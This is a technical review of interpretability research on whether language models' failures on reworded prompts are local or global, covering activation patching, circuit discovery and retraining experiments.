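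There is strong evidence that failures are widespread and good evidence that some are compositional. But a failure can be both widespread and compositional and still be local, so any conclusion about whether it is local or global has to rest on what happens when researchers intervene inside the model or retrain it.

### One faulty gate

A model could have two procedures for addition, one exact and one that guesses from similar sums in the training data. A single attention head might send sums written in digits to the exact procedure and everything else to the guessing one. The model would then get most sums written in words wrong, even though it can read number words and add. If the head also misdirected Roman numerals and sums inside stories, this one fault would cause errors on thousands of prompts that seem to have little in common.

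If a single attention head causes a compositional failure, the failure is local even when it is widespread, and correcting that head would fix all of it. A model might also get just one odd question wrong because thousands of components each push it slightly towards the wrong answer, which makes the failure global even though it affects only that question.

A gate of this kind would be easy to miss, because the error may not become visible until much later in the network. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five wordings of one counting instruction, for which the correct count was 10. The model answered 14 to the original wording, 8 to two others and 10 to the remaining two. The logit lens showed a 10 entering a late layer that helps to write the answer, both under the original wording and under one that led to the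 right count. Because the answers differed even though the same number entered that layer, the paper places the trigger somewhere before it.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching looks for the source of a failure by copying internal values from a run that went right into one that went wrong. For a failed variant, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an original task that the model gets right and a variant that it gets wrong.
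2. Run the model on the original and save its internal vectors.
3. Run it on the variant, but overwrite the vector at one site, such as the output of one attention head at one position, with the saved vector.
4. Let the later layers continue from there, and record the answer.
5. Repeat this for other sites.

If copying saved values from the successful run into the failed run at one site makes the answer correct, those values were sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. Noising copies values from the failed run into the successful one to see which sites the right answer depends on.

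Restoring a component in the failed run and disrupting it in the successful run can give different results. Suppose the new wording has disrupted components A and B. If the right answer needs both, restoring only one doesn't correct the failed run, but disrupting either one breaks the successful run. If A and B are backups for each other, restoring either one is enough to correct the failed run, and disrupting only one doesn't harm the successful run.

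It is more informative to record how far a patch moves the model than whether the answer changes. Let m, the margin, be the final score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. The share of the damage that a patch repairs is then

recovery = (m after patching − m on the variant) / (m on the original − m on the variant)

A successful patch does not always locate the fault. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the model's original answer, because no computation remains. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a milder form of this problem at earlier layers, where a copied vector carries the results of everything before it. Patching also requires matching positions in the two texts, which is simple when "Sue" replaces "Ann" but harder when "forty-four" takes up more tokens than "44".

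### When one patch is not enough

Suppose the right answer leads by 4 units on the original and trails by 4 on the variant. The new wording has shifted the margin by 8 units, and ten components each supply 0.8 of that shift. If their effects simply add up, restoring them one after another gives these margins:

| Components restored | Margin of the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | wrong |
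| 1 | −3.2 | wrong |
| 3 | −1.6 | wrong |
| 5 | 0 | tie |
| 6 | +0.8 | right |
| 10 | +4.0 | right |

A tester who patches ten components one at a time and records only the model's answers can see every patch fail, even when patching six of them together would work. Such a failure is still local, since even all ten components are a small part of a model with a thousand attention heads. A failed single-site patch therefore shows only that patching that site alone is not enough.

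The tester could have seen the pattern in the margins, because each patch recovers 10% of the shift. Without the margins, the tester might have to search through combinations of attention heads. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has only 144 heads, but there are about 11 billion ways to choose six of them.

The size of the wrong answer's lead also matters. If it had led by only 0.5 units, restoring any one of the ten components would have reversed the answer. So even when the same number of components causes two failures, the one with a small lead will tend to look local and the one with a large lead will tend to look global.

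*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes a failure that single patches could not undo. The prompt contained eight short descriptions, each with a label, and the model had to label a ninth as "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", the small model Pythia-1B never labelled a dog correctly. With balanced labels, it was right 56% of the time. Liu patched individual attention heads by copying their outputs from the balanced run into the failing one, and measured how much of the gap in the probability of "dog" this closed.

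| Heads restored | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

Patching four of the model's 128 heads closes most of the gap, though the best single head closes only a sixth of it. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that failures caused by context must be global. Liu patched every head and tried all 560 sets of three attention layers. The average set closed 18% of the gap, so patching a few layers at random does not usually work. The result is limited because answering "cat" after eight cats is not an absurd guess, and the patches restored performance that was barely better than chance to begin with.

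The heads also did more together than their separate effects would suggest. No head closes more than 16.7% of the gap alone, so four could close at most 66.8% if their effects added up. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that such interactions arise because later layers respond nonlinearly to the combined signal. For two components,

effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

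The interaction can also be negative. In a test where GPT-2 small had to choose between two names, disrupting 26 important heads lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 units, but disrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the 26 were working, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 were disrupted. Even precise scores for single heads may therefore fail to predict which set of heads will restore an answer.

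Single-site tests are even harder to interpret because other components can compensate for a change at the tested site. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers of different models, although it was noisy and incomplete.

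Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on. In four models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons and measured the contribution E of units further along:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. "Own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral point. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which always pushes against the signal and pushes less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

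If counterweights respond in the same way when a patch restores a signal, they will cancel part of the patch's effect. In the example with ten components, if they cancel a quarter of each restored 0.8, each patch has a net effect of 0.6, and the tester needs seven patches instead of six.

### Three models on reworded maths problems

The most direct evidence for global failures comes from Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*. They changed the names in 341 GSM8K problems and the format of the numbers in another 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then counted how many of each model's answers changed from right to wrong.

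For the first 60 flips of each model, Han and colleagues copied internal states from the original run into the variant run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two runs differed. In a separate test, they set the output of the attention or MLP block to zero in one layer at a time. Finally, they tried to repair each model by training a few layers or by adding a steering vector, the average difference between the model's internal states on originals and variants.

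| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips undone by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips undone by removing one MLP block | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Flips undone by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call a model's failures localized if patching undoes more than half of them. If patching undoes fewer than a tenth, they call the failures distributed when removing attention parts helps more often than removing MLP blocks, and entangled when removing MLP blocks helps more often. By these definitions, Llama's failures are localized, Mistral's are distributed and Qwen's are entangled. Distributed and entangled failures would both be global in the strict sense.

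They also compared the original and variant runs layer by layer with the logit lens. The leading tokens of the two runs diverged earlier in flips than in stable pairs. In Mistral, this happened at layer 9.1 on average in flips and layer 11.6 in stable pairs. The difference between the two runs also tended to keep growing through the later layers in flips, but this growth was a weak predictor. Given one flip and one stable pair, it would identify the flip 68% of the time in Mistral and 56% in Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

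The flip rates are surprisingly high. They are shares of all pairs, so Mistral must have solved at least 63% of the number problems in their original form and at most 37% after the change of format, a large drop for writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Han and colleagues don't report how many answers changed from wrong to right or how many were unreadable, so it is unclear how many of the flips were failures of reasoning.

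The labels are also less certain than the table suggests. Each class contains only one model, so differences between kinds of failure can't be separated from other differences between the models. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The distinction between distributed and entangled failures is based on small differences. Removing attention parts undid 27 of Mistral's flips, while removing MLP blocks undid 21. For Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. If the counts are treated as independent samples, neither difference is close to statistical significance.

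A bigger difficulty is that removing a single MLP block corrected 29 of the 60 Qwen failures, which Han and colleagues class as entangled. A failure that can be corrected by changing one block looks local. However, Qwen has 28 layers, so each failure had 28 chances to be corrected, and almost any disturbance might correct a narrow failure. Testing random disturbances of the same size would have shown how often that happens.

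The same doubt affects Llama's localized failures. Han and colleagues suggest that these failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, which patching can interrupt. But a typical Llama failure could be corrected by removing the attention part of any one of about six layers, or the MLP block of any one of about five. A narrow bottleneck should leave few places where a change helps. Perhaps Llama's wrong answers only narrowly beat the right ones, so that many changes could overturn them. The margins between the answers would settle this, but the study counts only restored answers.

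The low patching rates for Qwen and Mistral could have two other explanations. Han and colleagues patched one layer at a time, and patching several layers together might have worked, as patching four heads did in Pythia-1B. They also focused on the position of the final answer, and they acknowledge that the wording may affect the model earlier, while it is writing out its solution.

If a single faulty component caused the failures, a single repair should correct them. Even in Llama, where patching undid 72% of the sampled flips, no repair undid more than 12.2% of all flips. Part of this difference arises because a patch uses the saved state of the same problem in its original wording, whereas a repair has to work without it. Still, the result suggests that although individual failures in Llama may be local, they have no common fault that one small change could correct.

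Han and colleagues take the order of the repair rates as confirmation of their classes. The difference between Llama and Mistral is statistically significant, but the one between Llama and Qwen (27 of 222 flips versus 14 of 195) is not. Directly editing Qwen's MLP weights slightly reduced its number of correct answers.

### Scrambled word order

Phrase order is freer in Hindi and Malayalam than in English. *Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used this freedom to make variants of 1,319 translated GSM8K questions. A language model grouped the words into phrases, and a program shuffled the phrases within each sentence without moving them past conjunctions or punctuation. All six models tested did worse on the shuffled questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 61.8% in Hindi and from 76.9% to 61.9% in Malayalam.

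Damaged questions may explain part of this. Gemini, Google's model, labeled 9.4% of one shuffled set impossible to solve. If Gemma would otherwise have solved those questions at its usual rate, they would account for about 7 of the 14.5 points it lost in Hindi. That estimate is probably too high, because in a sample of 60 questions, a human annotator rejected 9, while Gemini had rejected 20.

For the patching experiment, Nhayakkat and colleagues chose 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam questions that Gemini had rated excellent and that Gemma had solved in the original order but failed after shuffling. They sorted the tokens into nine groups, such as verbs, numbers and phrases that join a quantity to a thing ("three cups of chicken feed"). Then they copied the residual stream for one group at a time, layer by layer.

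Patches worked best between layers 5 and 25 of Gemma's 42, and patching the quantity phrases restored the most answers. This fits Gemma's written solutions, where the most common mistake was attaching a quantity to the wrong thing. Shuffling the sentence seems to disturb the model's record of who has how many of what.

That account is plausible, but it does not identify a small set of components. Twenty layers are half the network, and the residual stream at a position contains the combined output of many heads and MLP blocks. Patches often work best in middle layers anyway, because in early layers a copied vector contains little information from the rest of the sentence, and by the late layers the relevant information has already reached the final position. Quantity phrases also contain more tokens than a single verb or number, so patching them replaces more of the model's state. Nhayakkat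 and colleagues correct for this when they compare layers, but not when they rank the groups by the share of answers restored.

Copying the right phrases can restore some of Gemma's answers, unlike in Qwen, but nobody has yet shown that a few heads are responsible. Gemma's failures therefore fit neither extreme in the English study.

### The 9.8 and 9.11 error

The most precise repair applies to a single question. In one prompt format, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly says that 9.8 is bigger than 9.11, but in another it says that 9.11 is bigger. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) copied the outputs of layer 10's attention heads from the successful run into the failing one. Copying all 32 heads corrected the answer every time, as did copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads. Copying only seven even-numbered heads, or any number of odd-numbered ones, never corrected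 it.

Sandoval infers from this sharp threshold that the model switches between discrete modes of computation. Simple addition can also produce a threshold, as between the fifth and sixth components in the example above. But if any eight heads succeed and any seven fail, addition can explain the threshold only if all sixteen contribute nearly the same amount. That would be strange in a trained network, where heads usually differ.

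The 1,000 trials add little evidence because at temperature zero they should all repeat the same computation. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and only two produced the error. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. The paper also describes the formats inconsistently, listing the same question-and-answer layout as the failing prompt in one place and the successful one in another. If the repair result is correct, it shows that a failure caused by layout can be local, but only for one comparison.

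### Training for invariance

Retraining can also test the case for global failure, since it can change many components at once. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K problems with Python programs as solutions. One form of the training replaced the names and numbers with placeholders. They then tested the models on variants with new numbers, all of which the same program should solve.

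The table shows Llama's results on 1,121 GSM8K problems and their variants when it answered with a program, before and after training with placeholders.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Originals right | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Variants right | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Variants right, ignoring rounding errors | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| Problems with the original right and at least one variant wrong | 431 | 212 |
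| Problems with every version wrong | 20 | 48 |

The last two rows ignore rounding errors as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model became more consistent without becoming more correct, because the gap between originals and variants barely changed (from 14.4 to 13.7 points) and the model failed every version of more problems than before. Their figures can also be read more favorably, since accuracy on the variants rose by more than five points and the gap without rounding errors shrank from 7.6 to 5.2 points.

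The improvement did not carry over to other settings. On MATH, a harder problem set, accuracy on the variants fell slightly, from 61.6% to 59.9%. When the model reasoned in prose instead of code, the number of GSM8K problems where it solved the original but got at least one variant wrong fell only from 611 to 584. If training had corrected a single gate that all these tasks share, the benefit should have spread further.

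About 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants have wrong answer keys, so even a perfect solver would appear to lose accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that filtering out these items changes the gaps only modestly. The variants test whether a model can reuse a method with new numbers, so they provide little evidence about how it responds to new wording.

Nhayakkat and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on Hindi questions in both original and shuffled word order. The share of shuffled questions it solved fell from 61.8% to 41.6% or 46.1%, depending on the training method. The researchers see this as a sign of a deeper limitation in how models generalise. But because the model got worse at a kind of question it was trained on, the training probably damaged its abilities in general, perhaps through overfitting to a small dataset. Its scores on questions in the original word order would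 show whether this happened.

Training worked much better in a narrower task. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. They first trained it only to give the same answer to two wordings of a question. It learned to say yes to everything, which made it perfectly invariant and useless. They then added a penalty for wrong answers:

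loss = disagreement between the two wordings + λ × error on the correct answer

The weight of the second term, λ, was set to 1. On 158 yes–no questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference well within chance. On X-rays from a different dataset, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. Training can therefore make answers much less sensitive to wording, at least for short yes–no questions, and some of this improvement transfers to a different dataset.

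Sadanandan and Behzadan first looked for a local cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal vector into many features. One feature in layer 17 responded strongly to some wordings but not to others. In their main example, MedGemma favoured yes by 8.75 units when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but no by 0.625 units when asked the equivalent question "Is pleural fluid present?" Removing the feature's contribution made the model favour yes on the second question, by 2.0 units.

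That patch recovered only 28% of the shift, but this was enough to reverse the answer because the wrong answer had a small lead. Randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average, or 0.75 units, which would also have been just enough to reverse it. The feature influences the answer more than the random ones do, but the reversal alone is poor evidence that it was the cause.

Because of this feature, Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained the layers around it, 15 to 19. Training layers 0 to 10 worked better. It reduced the average difference in margin between wordings by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. With all three choices, rewording no longer changed any answers on the validation questions. A successful repair at particular layers is therefore weak evidence that the fault began there.

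## What a circuit describes, and for which prompts

Researchers can start by working out how the model succeeds, rather than by searching a failed run for a fault. If they knew which components add 44 and 22, they could check what those components do when the same sum is written in words. Those components and their connections would form a circuit, which researchers identify as the cause of a behaviour only for a given set of prompts. A reworded question usually falls outside that set, which limits what researchers can learn about it from the circuit.

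### How researchers find a circuit

In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small continues the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The table lists the choices made in the study and what depends on each.

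| Step | Choice | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects | which wordings the circuit covers |
| Contrasting prompts | the same templates with three different names, so that no name appears twice | which information counts as part of the task |
| Score | the final score of the recipient's name minus that of the giver's name | which errors the analysis can register |
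| Ranking | how far the score falls when a component takes its value from the contrasting prompt | which components look important |
| Tests | running the circuit alone, and removing it | whether it looks sufficient and necessary |

A contrasting prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no repeated name, and so no single right answer. A component that only registers that a name should come next behaves the same way on both prompts. Patching it changes nothing, so it is left out of the circuit, even if the model cannot do the task without it.

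Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen routes to later components. They found that 26 of the 144 attention heads carry out three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this signal to steer a final group of heads away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name to the output. A few backup heads copy the name only when researchers switch off the usual ones, and two heads make the right answer less likely.

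To test whether these heads were enough for the task, Wang and colleagues kept them and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the contrasting prompts. They also checked whether the circuit contained everything the model used and nothing it did not need. The circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism, because all the MLP blocks kept running throughout, and the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP block after the first layer.

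### Attribution patching

Patching components one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by assuming that the score changes in a straight line. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write the estimate for a component c as

effect of c ≈ (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the contrasting one, a_c is the component's activation (its output) and L is the score. The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the activation, evaluated at the original prompt. When the activation is a vector, one multiplies the difference in each entry by that entry's gradient and adds the products.

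The estimate can be badly wrong where the score levels off. Suppose the score equals the activation up to a value of 1 and then stays at 1. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change in activation, −3, gives an estimate of −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

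Most methods then average the estimates over all the prompts and keep the highest-ranked connections. This can blend separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and identifying which item was in a given box. They scored each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a baseline with everything patched.

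In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes task, so the two tasks evidently need different components. But a single circuit found on a mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes task. A circuit can therefore pass a sufficiency test on a whole set of prompts even though the model handles half of them one way and half another.

### What the score leaves out

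The object being given should not affect who receives it, and in the templates, a drink and a set of keys are interchangeable. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of this kind. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

They counted a success only when the next word was the recipient's name. Wang and colleagues used a score that compares only the two names. By that measure GPT-2 was right 99.3% of the time, even though it gave the recipient's name an average probability of only 49%. Much of the remaining probability must have gone to words that were neither name. Some may have gone to "the", since "gave the keys to" can continue with "the car", but this is a guess. The score doesn't register a failure when the model prefers some other word to both names,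 so a circuit found with that score cannot explain those failures.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to split its internal vectors into features. A public catalogue labelled the feature that best separated failures from successes "cryptographic keys", which suggested that GPT-2 was confusing two meanings of "keys". But removing the feature did not raise accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five randomly generated sets of prompts, GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93% of the keys prompts, but this feature best separated failures from successes in only one set.

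### Known circuits on changed prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the GPT-2 circuit on prompts where it should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names then appear twice, so a method that rules out repeated names has no name left to choose. GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. Another version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so her name appears three times.

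The table shows the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. The last column is for circuits to which Nainani and colleagues added connections.

| Times the recipient is named | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the original circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original prompts repeat only John's name, so the circuit connects the heads that detect repetition only to John's second mention. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which hides the repetition of "Mary" and makes the circuit favor the right answer. The full model detects both repetitions, so it favors the right answer less strongly.

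Nainani and colleagues then added ten connections for each extra mention of Mary, which brought the circuit much closer to the model. A common measure of how much two circuits share is the Jaccard index, the number of parts they have in common divided by the number of parts found in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If circuit A contains heads 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B contains heads 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six heads, so J is 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its heads with the other. The two extended GPT-2 circuits have 120 and 130 connections and include all 110 connections of the original, so their J with the original is 0.92 and 0.85. All three circuits have the same 26 heads.

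Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. They built the new circuits by adding to the old one, which guaranteed some overlap, but in separate patching tests the same heads also mattered most on the new prompts. Still, one could not have predicted from the original circuit that two more mentions of Mary would cut the model's lead by almost two-thirds, because that effect ran through connections that had little influence on the original prompts.

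Rai and colleagues ran a broader test with 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variants changed the sentence structure, the subject matter or the complexity, for example by naming three people instead of two. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, which gave 136 pairs. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. None of those 7 pairs came from arithmetic or the completion of repeated sequences.

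One-way transfer may only mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more. But in some cases a circuit transferred poorly when only the position of the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

For indirect object identification in GPT-2, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. This can be reconciled with the findings of Nainani and colleagues, who emphasized how many parts the circuits shared, because Rai and colleagues tested whether one circuit reproduces the model's score on another variant. The original circuit in the table also fails that test, since its lead is more than twice the model's when Mary appears three times.

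Other studies disagree about how much wording matters to a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared sentence templates for matching verbs to their subjects in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the task with two names and found that the circuits clustered by sentence format.

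By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that still worked after most of six changes to its template. It recovered 81% to 88% of the behaviour in those cases, compared with 83% on the original, and failed only when an adverb came just before the verb.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the most useful comparison, because it also measures how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for two wordings of an instruction shared 74.9% of their connections, while circuits found on two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the circuit no more than a new sample of prompts would. Without such a baseline, a low overlap between the circuits for two wordings could just be noise.

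### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

An early study of a large model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), had similarly mixed results. It examined how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers picked out 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks. When they copied the values of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

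Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads track something general, such as "the second item in a list". To test this, they built a simplified version of the heads from questions with options labelled A to D, then changed the format. Changing the separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When the labels were random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance.

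With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Lieberum and colleagues noticed that the heads put almost no attention on the numbers, although the information at those positions seemed intact. They call this observation anecdotal, but it is a small example of a known circuit helping to locate a failure. They could make the observation only because they ran the model on the format that failed.

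### Recurring components and specific ones

A circuit that explained a task would presumably appear in most examples of that task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of the ARC science questions.

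For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by attribution and kept the top 10% as the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons in the MLP blocks. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components, but hundreds of thousands of neurons.

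They measured how consistent a circuit is by its reuse, the share of each example's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task's circuit S:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To see how specific a circuit is, they removed it and measured the fall in accuracy on its own task. They then subtracted the average fall on that task when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks. If removing addition's circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the others lowers it by 40 on average, the specificity gap is 20 points. The table gives the results with EAP-IG, except for the comparison between methods.

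| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard index, two tasks, same method | 0.56 | near zero for most pairs |
| Jaccard index, two methods, same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits made of whole components recur from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit does hardly more damage than removing another task's. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but almost none of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belong to the task's circuit. A second ranking method, relevance patching, which uses different rules to pass the gradient back through the model, gave similar results. Reuse was 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons. Removing a task's own circuit did more damage than removing another task's by 5.4 points for components and 26.8 points for neurons.

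The bottom two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with the idea that each task has its own circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks resemble each other (index 0.56) more than its circuit for one task resembles the one that relevance patching finds for the same task (index 0.23). For circuits of equal size, these indices mean that about 72% and 37% of the components are shared. The two methods still agree more than chance would produce, since two random selections of 10% of the components would have an index of only about 0.05.

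MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. In the two Gemma models, at least 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. The model with 234 components is Gemma, which has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block. Its circuits have roughly 20 components each, so removing a circuit disables most of the model's MLP blocks. Every task would probably fail without them, which may partly explain why the specificity gap is tiny.

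The gap stayed small (1.6 points) when Li and Subramani replaced the outputs with averages instead of zeros, so the method of removal does not explain it. They also found little specificity in the components that only one of two tasks used, except for addition. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Among the neuron circuits, the exception was indirect object identification, where removing the task's own circuit did not lower accuracy.

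In Gemma 2 2B, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, with good specificity and little reuse, rather than falling between neurons and components. Li and Subramani did not test larger models or multi-step tasks, and either might give different results.

Both kinds of circuit are hard to interpret when a model fails on a reworded question. The failed run may use the same heads and MLP blocks as the successful one only because the model needs those blocks for every task. A difference in neurons is little evidence of a problem, because successful runs of the same task also differ from one another in most of their neurons.

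### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may contain several circuits that fit equally well, so better methods would not necessarily identify a single one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits in it that always gave the right answer.

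The steps of the computation were also ambiguous. One procedure for computing "exclusive or" checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues tested both procedures against the network's internal states by changing a step in the procedure and making the matching change in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways, so these tests cannot determine which procedure the network follows.

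Nobody can search a language model this thoroughly, and we can't tell from the result for a toy network how many alternatives a large one has, but there are signs of the same problem. Rai and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) as evidence that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. In a GPT-2 example from *Query Circuits* (2025), the standard method failed to find a small, faithful circuit by analysing the prompt itself, but some of the circuits it found for paraphrases worked on the original prompt.

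Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. In the paper's own example, Méloux and colleagues replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal vectors to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

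This can happen because even random weights pass on some information about the words in the review. Researchers can therefore find information inside a network that the network never learned to use. Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, which they consider a minimal check. The example concerns a classifier rather than a circuit, but they report similar problems with circuits in toy networks.

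### From successes to failures

Researchers usually look for circuits using prompts that the model answers correctly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, for instance, kept only prompts that GPT-2 solved. A circuit found this way describes what certain components do when the model succeeds, but not the conditions under which the model will use them.

Suppose researchers have found a circuit that adds numbers written in digits, but the model gets the same sum wrong when it is written in words. The circuit might have received no usable numbers because earlier layers never converted "forty-four" to 44. It might have computed the correct answer, 66, but other components overrode it. Or the model might have processed the sum through different components. The description of the original circuit is the same in all three cases, so researchers have to run the failing prompt and intervene on the model's computation,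 as in the patching experiments of the previous section, which left many failures uncorrected.

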